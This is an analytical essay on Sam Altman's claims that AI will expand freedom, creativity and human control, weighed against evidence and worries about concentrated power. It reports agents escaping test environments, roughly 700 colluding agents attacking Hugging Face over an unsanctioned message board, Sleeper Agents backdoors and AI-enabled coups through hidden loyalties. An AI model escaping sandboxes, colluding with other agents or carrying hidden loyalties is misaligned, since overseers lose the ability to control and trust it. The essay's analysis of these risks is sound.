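| Freedom | People get more choice over their work and time, and can more easily start a business | AI does chores and supplies skills a founder would otherwise have to hire | Working hours and the number of small firms stay the same |
| Creativity | One person can make what used to need a team | AI turns a description into finished work | Assisted work is no better, or it all looks alike |
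| Control | People direct their own tools and keep a say in the future | AI follows instructions, and people can correct or refuse it | People lose skills, let chatbots decide for them or can't afford to refuse |

### Freedom at work

Sina headlined a July interview with Altman's warning not to expect a four-hour working week from AI. In the transcript in Huxiu, he admits that he himself still pastes text between chat apps and hunts for the easiest emails to answer, as he has for 20 years. Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work, could do much of this for him, and he wonders whether he secretly enjoys the old way.

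Danish workers have not gained much free time either. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 people in 11 occupations, including teachers, accountants and software developers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. In their 2025 paper, chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour a week. But the economists found no effect on recorded hours or pay, and most users spent the saved time on other work.

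The survey dates from 2023 and 2024, and today's agents can save far more time than those chatbots could. But however good the agent is, an employee who finishes early usually gets another task. People who work for themselves can go home, which is a good reason for Altman to emphasize small businesses so much.

Altman told Senra that the world is about to see "the greatest boom in people starting smaller businesses that we've ever seen" (Kelly, 2026, *We are about to see the greatest boom*). He thinks that starting a company used to take privilege, luck and resources, and that AI lowers the barrier. *Revenge Of The Idea Guys* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he expects AI to build products for founders who can't code. It could also handle tasks in other parts of the business, which would make one-person companies more practical.

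American figures don't yet show an AI-driven boom in new businesses. The Census Bureau counted about 3.5 million business applications in 2019 and 5.4 million in 2021, but that increase came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The annual total then stayed between 5 and 5.5 million through 2024. An application is also only a request for a tax number, and many applicants never hire anyone.

The evidence on one-person companies fits his forecast better. Carta, whose software many American start-ups use to track their shareholders, found that 36% of new start-ups in the first half of 2025 had a single founder, up from 24% in 2019. AI probably explains some of the rise, but Carta's figures don't measure how much. Investors seem less convinced than Altman, since in 2024 solo founders ran about a third of new start-ups but only 17% of those that raised venture capital.

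Nicholas Otis and colleagues tested whether AI helps small businesses in an experiment with 640 owners in Kenya. They randomly gave some owners an AI mentor based on GPT-4, which answered questions over WhatsApp, and gave the rest an ordinary business guide. On average, the mentor made no difference to business results. Owners who had been doing well before the experiment did about 15% better with it, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse, apparently because the struggling owners asked for help with harder problems.

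This result counts against the view that access to AI is enough to make people independent, because the people with the most to gain from a new source of advice did worse with it. But the mentor could only give advice, while a current agent can also build the website and do the accounts, so we can learn little from the experiment about whether Altman's founder would succeed today. Nobody seems to have run a similar trial with agents.

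### Creativity

Altman's favourite example of creativity is an eight- or ten-year-old making a complete video game, with ideas no adult would have. He told Collison that this reminded him of the early internet, and that when he was a boy it took a lot of suffering to write a program that barely did anything, while a child can now have a full 3D game in ten minutes.

The best test of whether AI can replace a team is an experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) gave 776 of its professionals a real product problem and randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Experts then scored the proposals. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average proposal to about the 59th percentile. Individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher, enough to move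 it to about the 64th. So one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. But the task took only one day, and writing a good proposal is much easier than making and selling the product.

AI seems to help people most when they are not very creative. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories, and let some of them see ideas from GPT-4. When writers could see up to five ideas, readers rated their stories about 8% more novel than unassisted ones, and the weakest writers gained the most. But the assisted stories were more similar to each other than the unassisted ones were.

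Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch found a more extreme case in 2025, when they reanalysed earlier brainstorming experiments. In one task, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Nine ChatGPT users, working independently, named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Only 6% of the ideas in the ChatGPT group were unique, compared with all of the ideas from people who worked without it.

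Sameness is a bigger problem for Altman's business boom than for creativity as a pleasure. A child who builds a game for her friends loses nothing if a thousand other children build similar ones, but an entrepreneur who wants to sell a Build-a-Breeze Castle has at least eight competitors with the same idea.

Another worry is that people will come to depend on AI for creative work. Harsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which 1,100 people did creative tasks with or without a language model, then did more of the same tasks alone. The model helped people while they had it, but afterwards those who had used it tended to do no better than the others, and in some cases did worse. Many Americans already expect AI to weaken creative thinking, and these results suggest that it can, at least over about an hour.

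Most people don't use ChatGPT mainly to make things, either. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, which summarizes research from June 2025, reports that 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce or do something, and 11% expressed a view or feeling. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* found that requests to produce or do something were more than twice as common at work as outside it. If ChatGPT were mostly freeing people's private creativity, such requests would probably be more common outside work.

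Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that writing, the most common creative use, fell from 34.1% of consumer requests in July 2024 to 21.4% in September 2026. Work requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2% over the same period. The figures come from OpenAI, which uses software to sort a million messages a month without any human reading them. The number of writing requests may not have fallen, because the number of users has grown enormously.

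These data also leave out some of the use that could support Altman's view. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes Codex and business accounts, and the child with the video game may well be using Codex. Results from outside researchers vary a lot with who is in the sample. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) classified 61.1% of its conversations as work, while *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, put the figure for India at 18.5%. Its Indian sample was young and included many students, so the real difference between India and Australia is probably smaller.

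### Control over one's own tools

A person who directs an AI tool needs to know enough to notice when it goes wrong, and several studies suggest that using AI reduces this knowledge. In one of them, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to spot bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients. A few months after they started, they found one in only 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. The AI may still have saved lives overall, since it helps doctors find growths when they use it.

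Two experiments also found that people can learn less when AI helps them. At Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with AI help. The AI group scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and wasn't significantly faster. In Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand secondary school students practise mathematics with or without a chatbot. Students who used an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower in a later exam than those who had none. But the harm depends a lot on how companies design the product and how people use it. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers did almost no harm, and Shen and Tamkin's programmers learned more when they asked the AI to explain things.

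Losing a skill isn't always a loss of freedom. Few people miss long division, and Altman told Collison how much he admired the old programmers who had managed with punch cards. He also described a day when Codex went down at OpenAI. Collison joked that everyone had forgotten how to code, and Altman replied that they hadn't "all the way", but that the outage had made people wonder what would happen if they couldn't. Programmers who can no longer code can't work when the tool fails, and they can't check what it has done. The second problem is more serious for Altman, because he wants people to stay in charge of superintelligence.

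People might also keep their skills and still let a chatbot choose for them. In *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, Rijo (2026) reports that practical guidance has been the largest topic on ChatGPT every month since March 2025. Among American users, decisions account for 21.6% of work requests, more than any other use. Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year.

The figure for decisions is less alarming than it sounds. Earlier OpenAI research used an official American job category, "making decisions and solving problems", which would cover both a manager comparing two suppliers and one who does whatever ChatGPT tells her. Free legal advice may also make someone more independent. Altman clearly sees AI advice this way. He told Senra he wanted an agent that could read far more about his company than any person could and then advise him on major decisions.

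The best evidence on when advice replaces judgement comes from a January 2026 paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who used software to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could seriously distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, such as when a user asks Claude to write a message to a partner and sends it word for word. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, and about one in 6,000 had severe potential to distort actions.

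These rates are low, but ChatGPT handled about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. Assuming ten messages per conversation, even the lower rate would mean about 40,000 such conversations a day. Users tended to rate these conversations higher than ordinary ones at the time, but those who had evidently acted on Claude's judgement about a decision were less pleased, and some regretted it. A company that trains its model on users' ratings could therefore make the problem worse while its customers seem happier.

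There is fairly good evidence that AI makes individuals more creative, but little evidence that it leads to more small firms. The findings on independent judgement are somewhat worrying. Nearly all of this evidence covers only a few hours or months of use, often of models that are now obsolete.

### Keeping a say in the future

Altman's idea of control covers more than how an individual uses a chatbot. In a post on X in early November 2026, he said that OpenAI opposed a future in which people merely perform tasks that AI systems consider worth rewarding. Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future* (2026) quotes him as writing that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress".

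Two weeks later, Altman told the *New York Times* that he and Brockman both thought handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", though they differed about the risks and safeguards. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) adds that he thought control could pass to AI by accident as well as by design. In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written in a post that automating everything would be "unfulfilling, and it would be dangerous". The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki warn* summarised the post.

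On 30 November he and Brockman tried to turn the principle into a policy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls human empowerment both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. OpenAI favours measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

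In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that the post doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it or what would happen if one didn't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) jokes that it's a pity nobody could do something about it. Downes and Landymore are a bit unfair. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its test environment, and that this significantly hurt its competitive position. By pausing, it accepted some limit, even if it can't yet say where the next one is.

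A deeper doubt is whether people could direct something much cleverer than themselves. In his newsletter post *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz called this his biggest disagreement with OpenAI, which seemed to assume that AI would remain a "mere tool" under human direction. If Mowshowitz is right, limiting how smart AI gets may be the only kind of control that works, and the November proposal improves on the position he criticised.

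### Can workers refuse AI?

On the day the press covered the X post, the software developer Andrew O'Shei replied that the future Altman opposes has already arrived. In *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem* (2026), he argued that many industries now reward whoever uses AI the most. He wrote that developers can refuse AI coding tools, but those who do will be outperformed by their colleagues and lose their jobs. He concluded that human agency in the market is "largely an illusion".

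O'Shei exaggerates when he says that AI systems already decide what gets rewarded. Employers and customers decide that, and people can argue with them, vote for laws that bind them or join a union. But his point about refusal already applies at some companies. Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, told Collison on an earlier episode of Cheeky Pint that he had fired engineers who had no good reason for not trying the company's AI tools. Tobi Lütke of Shopify told his staff in 2025 that using AI was now a basic expectation and would count in performance reviews. Altman praised Lütke to Senra as the chief executive furthest ahead on AI, and mentioned approvingly that Lütke thought companies had to adopt agents or die.

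*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, makes O'Shei's argument about whole societies. It argues that firms and governments listen to people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI supplies these more cheaply, institutions that keep people in important roles lose to those that don't. People could lose most of their influence this way without any AI seizing it or anyone deciding to give it up, so a rule against ceding control to superintelligence wouldn't obviously prevent the loss.

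Altman's best reply is that cheap AI tools make it easier to leave a job. A programmer who hates her employer's AI policy can start her own firm, with AI doing work that would once have required investors and staff. She would probably still use AI, but she would decide how.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen examined this kind of escape in "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom" (1983). He imagined ten people in a locked room with one heavy key. Any of them may use the key to leave, but only the first to do so gets out. Each person is therefore free to leave, although they cannot all do so. Cohen thought workers were in this position because any one of them might open a shop, but there was only room for a limited number of shopkeepers.

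In Cohen's terms, Altman is promising many more keys. He is right that AI makes it cheaper to open a shop. But the number of shops also depends on how many customers there are, and AI can reduce what customers will pay. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou (2024) found that after ChatGPT came out, freelance writers and editors on the platform Upwork got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. AI made it harder for these people to work for themselves. Altman could answer that cheap software also creates demand, since a bakery that would never have hired a programmer may pay a neighbour a little for a custom ordering system. This is plausible, but the business statistics don't show it yet.

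A worker's freedom to refuse also depends on things AI doesn't supply, such as savings or unemployment benefits that last long enough to find another job. Altman partly concedes this in *Our principles*, where he writes that governments may need to consider new economic models so that everyone can take part in creating value. For most employees, a decent safety net would probably do more to make refusal possible than a better chatbot would.

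### Do cures and freedom compete?

Illness is one of the main things that stops people from doing what they want, which weakens Altman's contrast between cures and freedom. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that freedom consists in what people are actually able to do, and on that view a cure is a very direct gain in freedom. Angela de Boer and colleagues (2009) pooled 36 studies and found that 34% of cancer survivors were unemployed, compared with 15% of healthy people.

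Even the fear of illness keeps people from starting businesses. Robert Fairlie, Kanika Kapur and Susan Gates (2011) found that the share of Americans who own a business rises from about 25% just before age 65 to 28% just after. At 65, people become eligible for public health insurance and no longer need an employer to provide it. A man who stays in a job he dislikes because its insurance pays for his wife's chemotherapy would gain more freedom from her cure than from an AI tool that builds apps.

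The two aims also share most of their technology. The same general-purpose models that write code for a new business can help design a protein, and OpenAI's post of 30 November lists new businesses and treatments for diseases in the same sentence. Altman's complaint makes more sense if it is about what the industry talks about and who stays in charge, rather than how the industry should spend its money.

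The two goals can still conflict in particular cases. Altman once imagined having to choose between curing cancer and tutoring every student because there wasn't enough computing power for both. A company may also have to keep a model that is very good at biology away from ordinary users. Altman allows for this in *Our principles*, where he can imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". He later ridiculed a larger and less honest version of this trade-off.

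The most important conflict comes from Altman's own position in November, when he and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of the future by building it. If curing the hardest cancers requires superintelligence, a limit that keeps people in control will delay those cures, and some patients will die waiting. Altman may be right to accept this, because losing control would be so hard to undo, but he hasn't said how long a delay he would accept.

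## How the vision relates to his warnings about concentrated power

Altman told Shamani that AI could go badly wrong in two ways. According to TechRadar, the first is a "loss of control to AI", in which people hand the future, on purpose or by accident, to systems far more capable than themselves. The second is that one person, company or country becomes far too powerful. Either outcome would leave ordinary people with little of the freedom and control that Altman wants AI to give them.

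Altman had already connected the second danger to cancer in February 2026, in a speech at an AI summit in New Delhi. He warned against accepting "effective totalitarianism" in exchange for a cure for cancer, but he didn't think the trade was necessary, so he seems to expect cures without concentrated power. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* summarises his view that concentrating AI in one company or country would be ruinous. The February speech makes the complaint at least six months older than the "dear peasants" speech, so Amodei's post in August can't have been its origin.

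At the same summit, a reporter asked Altman about concentrated power. Metro Vaartha's *I share concerns about concentrated AI power* reports that he called giving all of AI's power to one company or country "disastrously bad", even for the sake of safety. He accepted that giving everyone the tools has downsides too.

### Why guarding against one danger can worsen the other

Suppose a company trains a model that can teach an amateur to make a dangerous virus. If a billion people can use it and one in ten million wants to start an epidemic, about a hundred people who want to start one now have the means. If only a thousand vetted researchers can use it, almost certainly none of them wants to start one. But the company then has an ability that nobody else has, and it decides who may share it.

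Accidents work in much the same way. If every developer of superintelligence had a 1% chance of losing control of it, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 3% with three developers and 40% with fifty. Having more developers would therefore make power less concentrated but increase the risk that one of them loses control.

This calculation assumes that a single accident is enough to ruin everything, which defenders of wide access dispute. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, calls concentrated power the greatest risk and argues that defending critical infrastructure requires broad access to AI. If thousands of hospitals and power companies have AI about as good as an attacker's, they may be able to contain one system that goes wrong. Containment is more plausible for attacks on software, which a company can often repair within days, than for a biological virus,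 since a vaccine takes months to make and distribute.

Altman addressed the virus problem in his April statement of principles, calling for countermeasures that work against any pathogen. Cleaner indoor air would be one example. Most buildings don't have it, but if they did, wide access to biological AI would be much less dangerous.

He also ranks misuse lower than many safety researchers do. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that Altman largely agreed with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who had spoken before him, but saw two main dangers instead of Bengio's three. The one he left out was presumably misuse, which Bengio usually lists alongside the other two. Misuse is the best reason for restricting a model that people can still control, so omitting it makes wide access look less risky than it is.

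Altman's historical argument for wide access is weak. Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence* quotes him, perhaps in translation, as claiming that humanity has suffered long-term harm every time it gave up freedom for security. But compulsory vaccination took away some freedom and helped eradicate smallpox.

### What he said about power in 2026

Two years earlier, Altman had mostly worried about which countries would lead. He wrote in the *Washington Post* that the world had to choose between AI led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian alternative, with "no third option" (Fortune, 2024). By 2026 he was warning against any single country becoming too powerful, presumably including the United States.

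In June, Altman told G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine" (The Star, *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants*, 2026). In early September, he told an audience that OpenAI didn't want to be the only company or to "suck up all value" (Allen, *Axios interview*, 2026).

Altman made his fullest statement on concentrated power at the UN Security Council on 23 September. He argued that nobody should be able to use the most powerful models to force a worldview on everyone else. This had to hold even where concentrated power would benefit him, he said, according to iFeng's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026). He wanted developers to train a model only if they could make an "extremely strong" case that people would stay in control of it, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* (2026). He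 considered even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe unacceptable.

Less than two weeks later, he asked the world to accept "some bad things happening" (Tangermann, 2026, *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*). The two statements are compatible if he meant only harms like scams. An engineered epidemic falls between a scam and a lasting loss of control, and the choice between wide and narrow access matters most in that case.

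Altman agrees with his main rival, Amodei, about the pace of AI development, at least in public. After Amodei called for slower development in September, Altman said, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Free Press Journal. He also supported giving independent evaluators access to AI systems. Shontell (2026) reports in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* that Altman alluded to a pact with other companies to slow down and said he would defy his investors if he had to pause or stop.

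Such a pact could reduce the risk of losing control but concentrate power further, because a few large companies would decide together how fast everyone gets better AI. Agreements like this between competitors are suspect under American law. By late September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were facing an antitrust lawsuit, which Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026) listed among its related stories under a headline about whether this was AI safety or collusion. The pact also hasn't obviously slowed anyone. Free Press Journal cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models.

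In his interview with the *New York Times* on 18 November, Altman warned again about the danger of giving control to AI, and said that people in Silicon Valley increasingly consider or even advocate doing so. EconoTimes also reports that he said OpenAI could succeed without him or Brockman. That modest remark doesn't show how much power the two of them have while they stay.

### Three ways to govern superintelligence

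Altman was more specific in private. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported in October that he had told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) gives more detail about them:

- **An international inspector.** A body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would inspect developers whose models passed certain thresholds and impose safety requirements. Altman leans towards this.
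- **A merger of the main AI companies.** He called this the Demis plan, evidently after Demis Hassabis.
- **A single winner.** One company would get far enough ahead to stop all the others. He called this the Eliezer plan and opposes it.

The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) quotes Altman's phrase for the endgame in which one company dominates, which is that the winner would "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. The phrase refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless development stops, and it is a little unfair to him. In 2022 Yudkowsky did use destroying all GPUs as an example of how drastic an action might have to be, but he has since campaigned for an international treaty to halt development, which would leave no company with superintelligence.

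Altman's preference fits his stated principles best, because governments would gain decision rights without having to own the AI. But the nuclear precedent is less reassuring about concentrated power. The treaty behind most IAEA inspections lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, while nearly all others agree to do without them. An AI version could similarly protect whoever was ahead when it began. Altman seems aware of this risk, since he told the Security Council that standards should not lock in established companies and should suit both open and closed models.

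The two countries that matter most, the United States and China, showed little interest. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the same meeting that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". China's ambassador warned against powers that seek "digital hegemony" and recommended open-source models. Britain was keener and promised to put the control of AI at the centre of the G20, which it leads next year.

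Altman intends to keep racing until there is an inspector. Huxiu reports that he told staff OpenAI couldn't give up its competitive position while it waited for others to agree. At the Security Council three weeks earlier, he had said that beating other companies was no reason for rash decisions. He could reply that keeping up isn't rash, and that a company that falls behind has no influence over the rules. But every other company can say the same, and Anthropic has made a similar argument for most of its existence.

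### A trillion AIs instead of one

If there is no inspector, Altman hopes there will still be too many AIs for any one of them to dominate. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes him saying in the Cheeky Pint interview that he prefers "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" to one AI with a trillion IQ. He thinks human societies are robust because many people check one another and work together, and he used to worry that AI would lead towards one central mind instead. Now that teams of AI agents work well, he sees a better direction, and he says OpenAI will push for it.

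This is an attractive picture, and it addresses both dangers. A single AI with bad goals would have to get past many others, and a single owner would have a lot of competition. But both advantages depend on the AIs being independent. People disagree because they have different parents, jobs and interests, whereas a million copies of one model have the same training and probably the same flaws.

OpenAI's agents have already shown how this can fail. In July, during an internal security test, a group of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. There were many agents, but most helped one another instead of keeping one another in check. Agents from rival companies might behave differently,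 and OpenAI could train some agents to report others.

The vision also leaves out who runs the trillion AIs. If three companies train and host them in their own data centres, those companies can retrain them or switch them off. Altman told the New Delhi summit that most of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside data centres by the end of 2028. If he is roughly right, who owns the data centres will matter more than how many AIs run in them.

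Altman also doesn't think numbers alone would be enough. According to Parekh, he said that isolating and monitoring powerful models works only up to a point, after which people need real confidence that the models want humans to stay in control.

### How a few people could seize power

The most detailed analysis of Altman's second danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. They argue that would-be dictators have always needed other people's cooperation, and that advanced AI could remove this need. In August 1991, for example, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. A robot soldier would refuse such an order only if somebody had designed it to.

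Davidson and his colleagues describe three things that would make such a coup easier. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone at an AI company could give its models a hidden loyalty, which would spread to every ministry and army that used them. And a small group could have exclusive use of AI that is extremely good at hacking, strategy or designing weapons, perhaps because the group had got ahead of its rivals and kept its best models to itself.

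Some experimental evidence supports the worry about hidden loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported training models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. The researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the behaviour, but an outside auditor wouldn't.

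The rest of the argument is a forecast. A coup by the head of an AI company would also need factories, drones or control of an army, and many people would probably notice. They might also get warnings from other companies' models. I still wouldn't call the risk small, because the precautions against it are cheap and few are in place.

Forethought's remedies partly support Altman. The report recommends sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups, checking models for hidden loyalties, and avoiding a single centralised AI project unless other risks make one necessary. The exception implies that reducing the risk of a coup can increase the risk of an accident.

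But the analysis also counts the heads of AI companies among the possible plotters, and ChatGPT does little to prevent a plot of this kind, because the companies have more capable models internally than the public can use. A billion people using an older model may be unable to stop a few people using a newer one. Altman told Axios in September that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon", and the company announced that month that one of its models had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

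### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes people losing influence without anyone plotting it, because institutions stop depending on them. It considers this loss separately in the economy, the state and culture, which has so far spread through human minds.

The paper argues that the three losses would reinforce one another. Voters might normally ask the state to correct an economy that no longer needed them. But a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have a strong reason to protect them, and AI systems might write much of what voters read about the subject. Elections could continue but have less and less influence.

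If everyone had a capable and loyal AI adviser, it could warn them of the problem and help them organise. This is close to Altman's own hope and a good reason to want the advisers to be widely available. But people can notice a problem without being able to stop it. Most governments agreed in 1992 that climate change was dangerous, and emissions kept rising for decades because no country wanted to bear the cost of acting first. A firm that kept its human managers while its competitors replaced theirs would be in a similar position to a country that acted first.

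Wide access to AI protects much less against this danger than against a coup. It could even speed it up, because as more firms get cheap AI, they can stop depending on people faster. Altman's best answer is in his Security Council speech. According to iFeng, he said that AI should not make people cogs in a machine, that there are many things it shouldn't automate, and that the gains from science and growth should serve the people. These are the right aims, but a company that sells automation has little reason to limit what it automates on its own.

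### Does OpenAI spread power?

OpenAI spreads access widely. It reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one in seven people on Earth, and most of them pay nothing. Its models have also become far cheaper to use. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, developers paid $30 per million tokens (word fragments) they sent it. Sixteen months later, OpenAI charged 15 cents per million for GPT-4o mini, which was nearly as good on many tests.

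But access isn't equal. In December 2024 OpenAI introduced a $200-a-month subscription that allows much heavier use of its best models. That price is close to India's monthly economic output per person. OpenAI later gave Indians a free year of a cheaper plan, which helps with ordinary use but doesn't allow as much use of the best models as the $200 plan.

OpenAI also restricts some abilities. In his statement of principles, Altman writes that the company was nervous about releasing GPT-2, a model that could do little more than continue a text, and that this worry was misplaced in retrospect. In February 2026, OpenAI began asking people who wanted its models' full hacking abilities to verify their identity. This is a sensible precaution of much the same kind as Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, so the two companies differ in how much they restrict.

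Ownership of OpenAI is far more concentrated than access to its products. After the company's restructuring in October 2025, its non-profit foundation held about 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Altman received no shares. Using its products gives people no stake in the company, and the public can't yet buy shares on a stock exchange. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI won't be listed before 2027.

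OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, by its own figures. Altman defends this in his statement of principles by arguing that buying so much computing power will make AI cheap enough for everyone. The price of GPT-4o mini suggests this can work. But few other organisations can afford anything similar, so the spending that widens access also makes it harder to compete with OpenAI. OpenAI depends on Nvidia for chips and on partners for data centres, which limits its power somewhat, though mainly by giving some of it to other large companies.

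OpenAI's conduct falls furthest short of Altman's principles on who makes decisions. Those principles call for key decisions to come from "democratic processes" and "egalitarian principles". OpenAI's rulebook for its models, the Model Spec, lets users direct the AI only within limits set by developers, who work within limits set by OpenAI. In 2025 the company consulted about a thousand people around the world on the rulebook and changed parts of it, but OpenAI chose which changes to adopt.

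On paper, the foundation has the final say, because it appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Altman told a Bloomberg conference in June 2023 that nobody should trust one person with this technology, and that it was important that the board could fire him. The board fired him that November. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them with valuable shares at stake, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

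Public officials have more independent power over OpenAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions on the 2025 restructuring, including some that protect the authority of the foundation's safety committee. EconoTimes reports that California's attorney general is now suing to make OpenAI stop its agents from escaping test environments, after at least 80 incidents. Altman himself has asked governments not to leave such matters to companies like his.

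Altman's position on regulation has varied. In 2023 he suggested to the US Senate that an agency should license the most capable models. OpenAI opposed a Californian safety bill in 2024, and in 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. Brockman helped fund a political group that campaigns against strict state laws on AI. By September 2026 Altman wanted national and international standards, with ways for countries to verify that companies comply.

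OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up their own standards body, which Huxiu expects by early 2027. They haven't agreed whether it should test models itself or leave this to others. An industry body can start work sooner than a treaty organisation, but the public has no vote in it. Gizmodo reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, complained that a handful of men have almost unlimited power over AI. A body run by their companies wouldn't satisfy him.

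### Anthropic on the same terms

Anthropic's structure looks different but has a similar weakness. Fortune described the structure in October, when the company filed to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company they own, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote.

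| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Free and paid versions; some hacking abilities only for verified users | Free and paid versions; Mythos Preview only for selected users |
| Open-weight models | Two, released in 2025 | None by August 2026 |
| Who chooses the board | The non-profit foundation | The trust chooses a majority |
| Control of most other shareholder votes | No majority owner after the 2025 restructuring | Seven co-founders, with 50.1% |
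| Formal vote for users | None | None |

Anthropic gives its founders more formal power than Altman has at OpenAI. They can outvote every other shareholder on most questions, and their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Anyone who worries about a few people controlling superintelligence should find this uncomfortable, however good the founders' intentions are.

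The best defence of the arrangement is that control by ordinary shareholders may be worse. Investors who want quick profits could punish a company for delaying a dangerous model, and founders with a secure majority can ignore them. Anthropic made a related argument when it announced the trust in 2023, saying that a company whose products could harm people other than its customers and owners needs directors who are accountable for more than profit. The founders would also have less reason to put money first if they gave away most of their wealth.

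Anthropic also has the more consistent record on regulation. It endorsed California's 2025 AI transparency law, while OpenAI did not, and it has funded a group that supports AI safeguards. OpenAI has the better claim to spreading power through open-weight models. Unlike Anthropic, it signed the letter that Politis describes, which urged Washington not to restrict open-source AI. People who download an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the company later decides, which gives them more independence than a ChatGPT account does.

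Both companies answer to a small group that the public didn't choose. The foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees select their own successors. Shareholders can't simply vote them out, which protects them from investor pressure, but the public can't remove them either. The trust hasn't faced a crisis like OpenAI's in 2023, so nobody knows whether its directors could remove a founder whom the staff wanted to keep.
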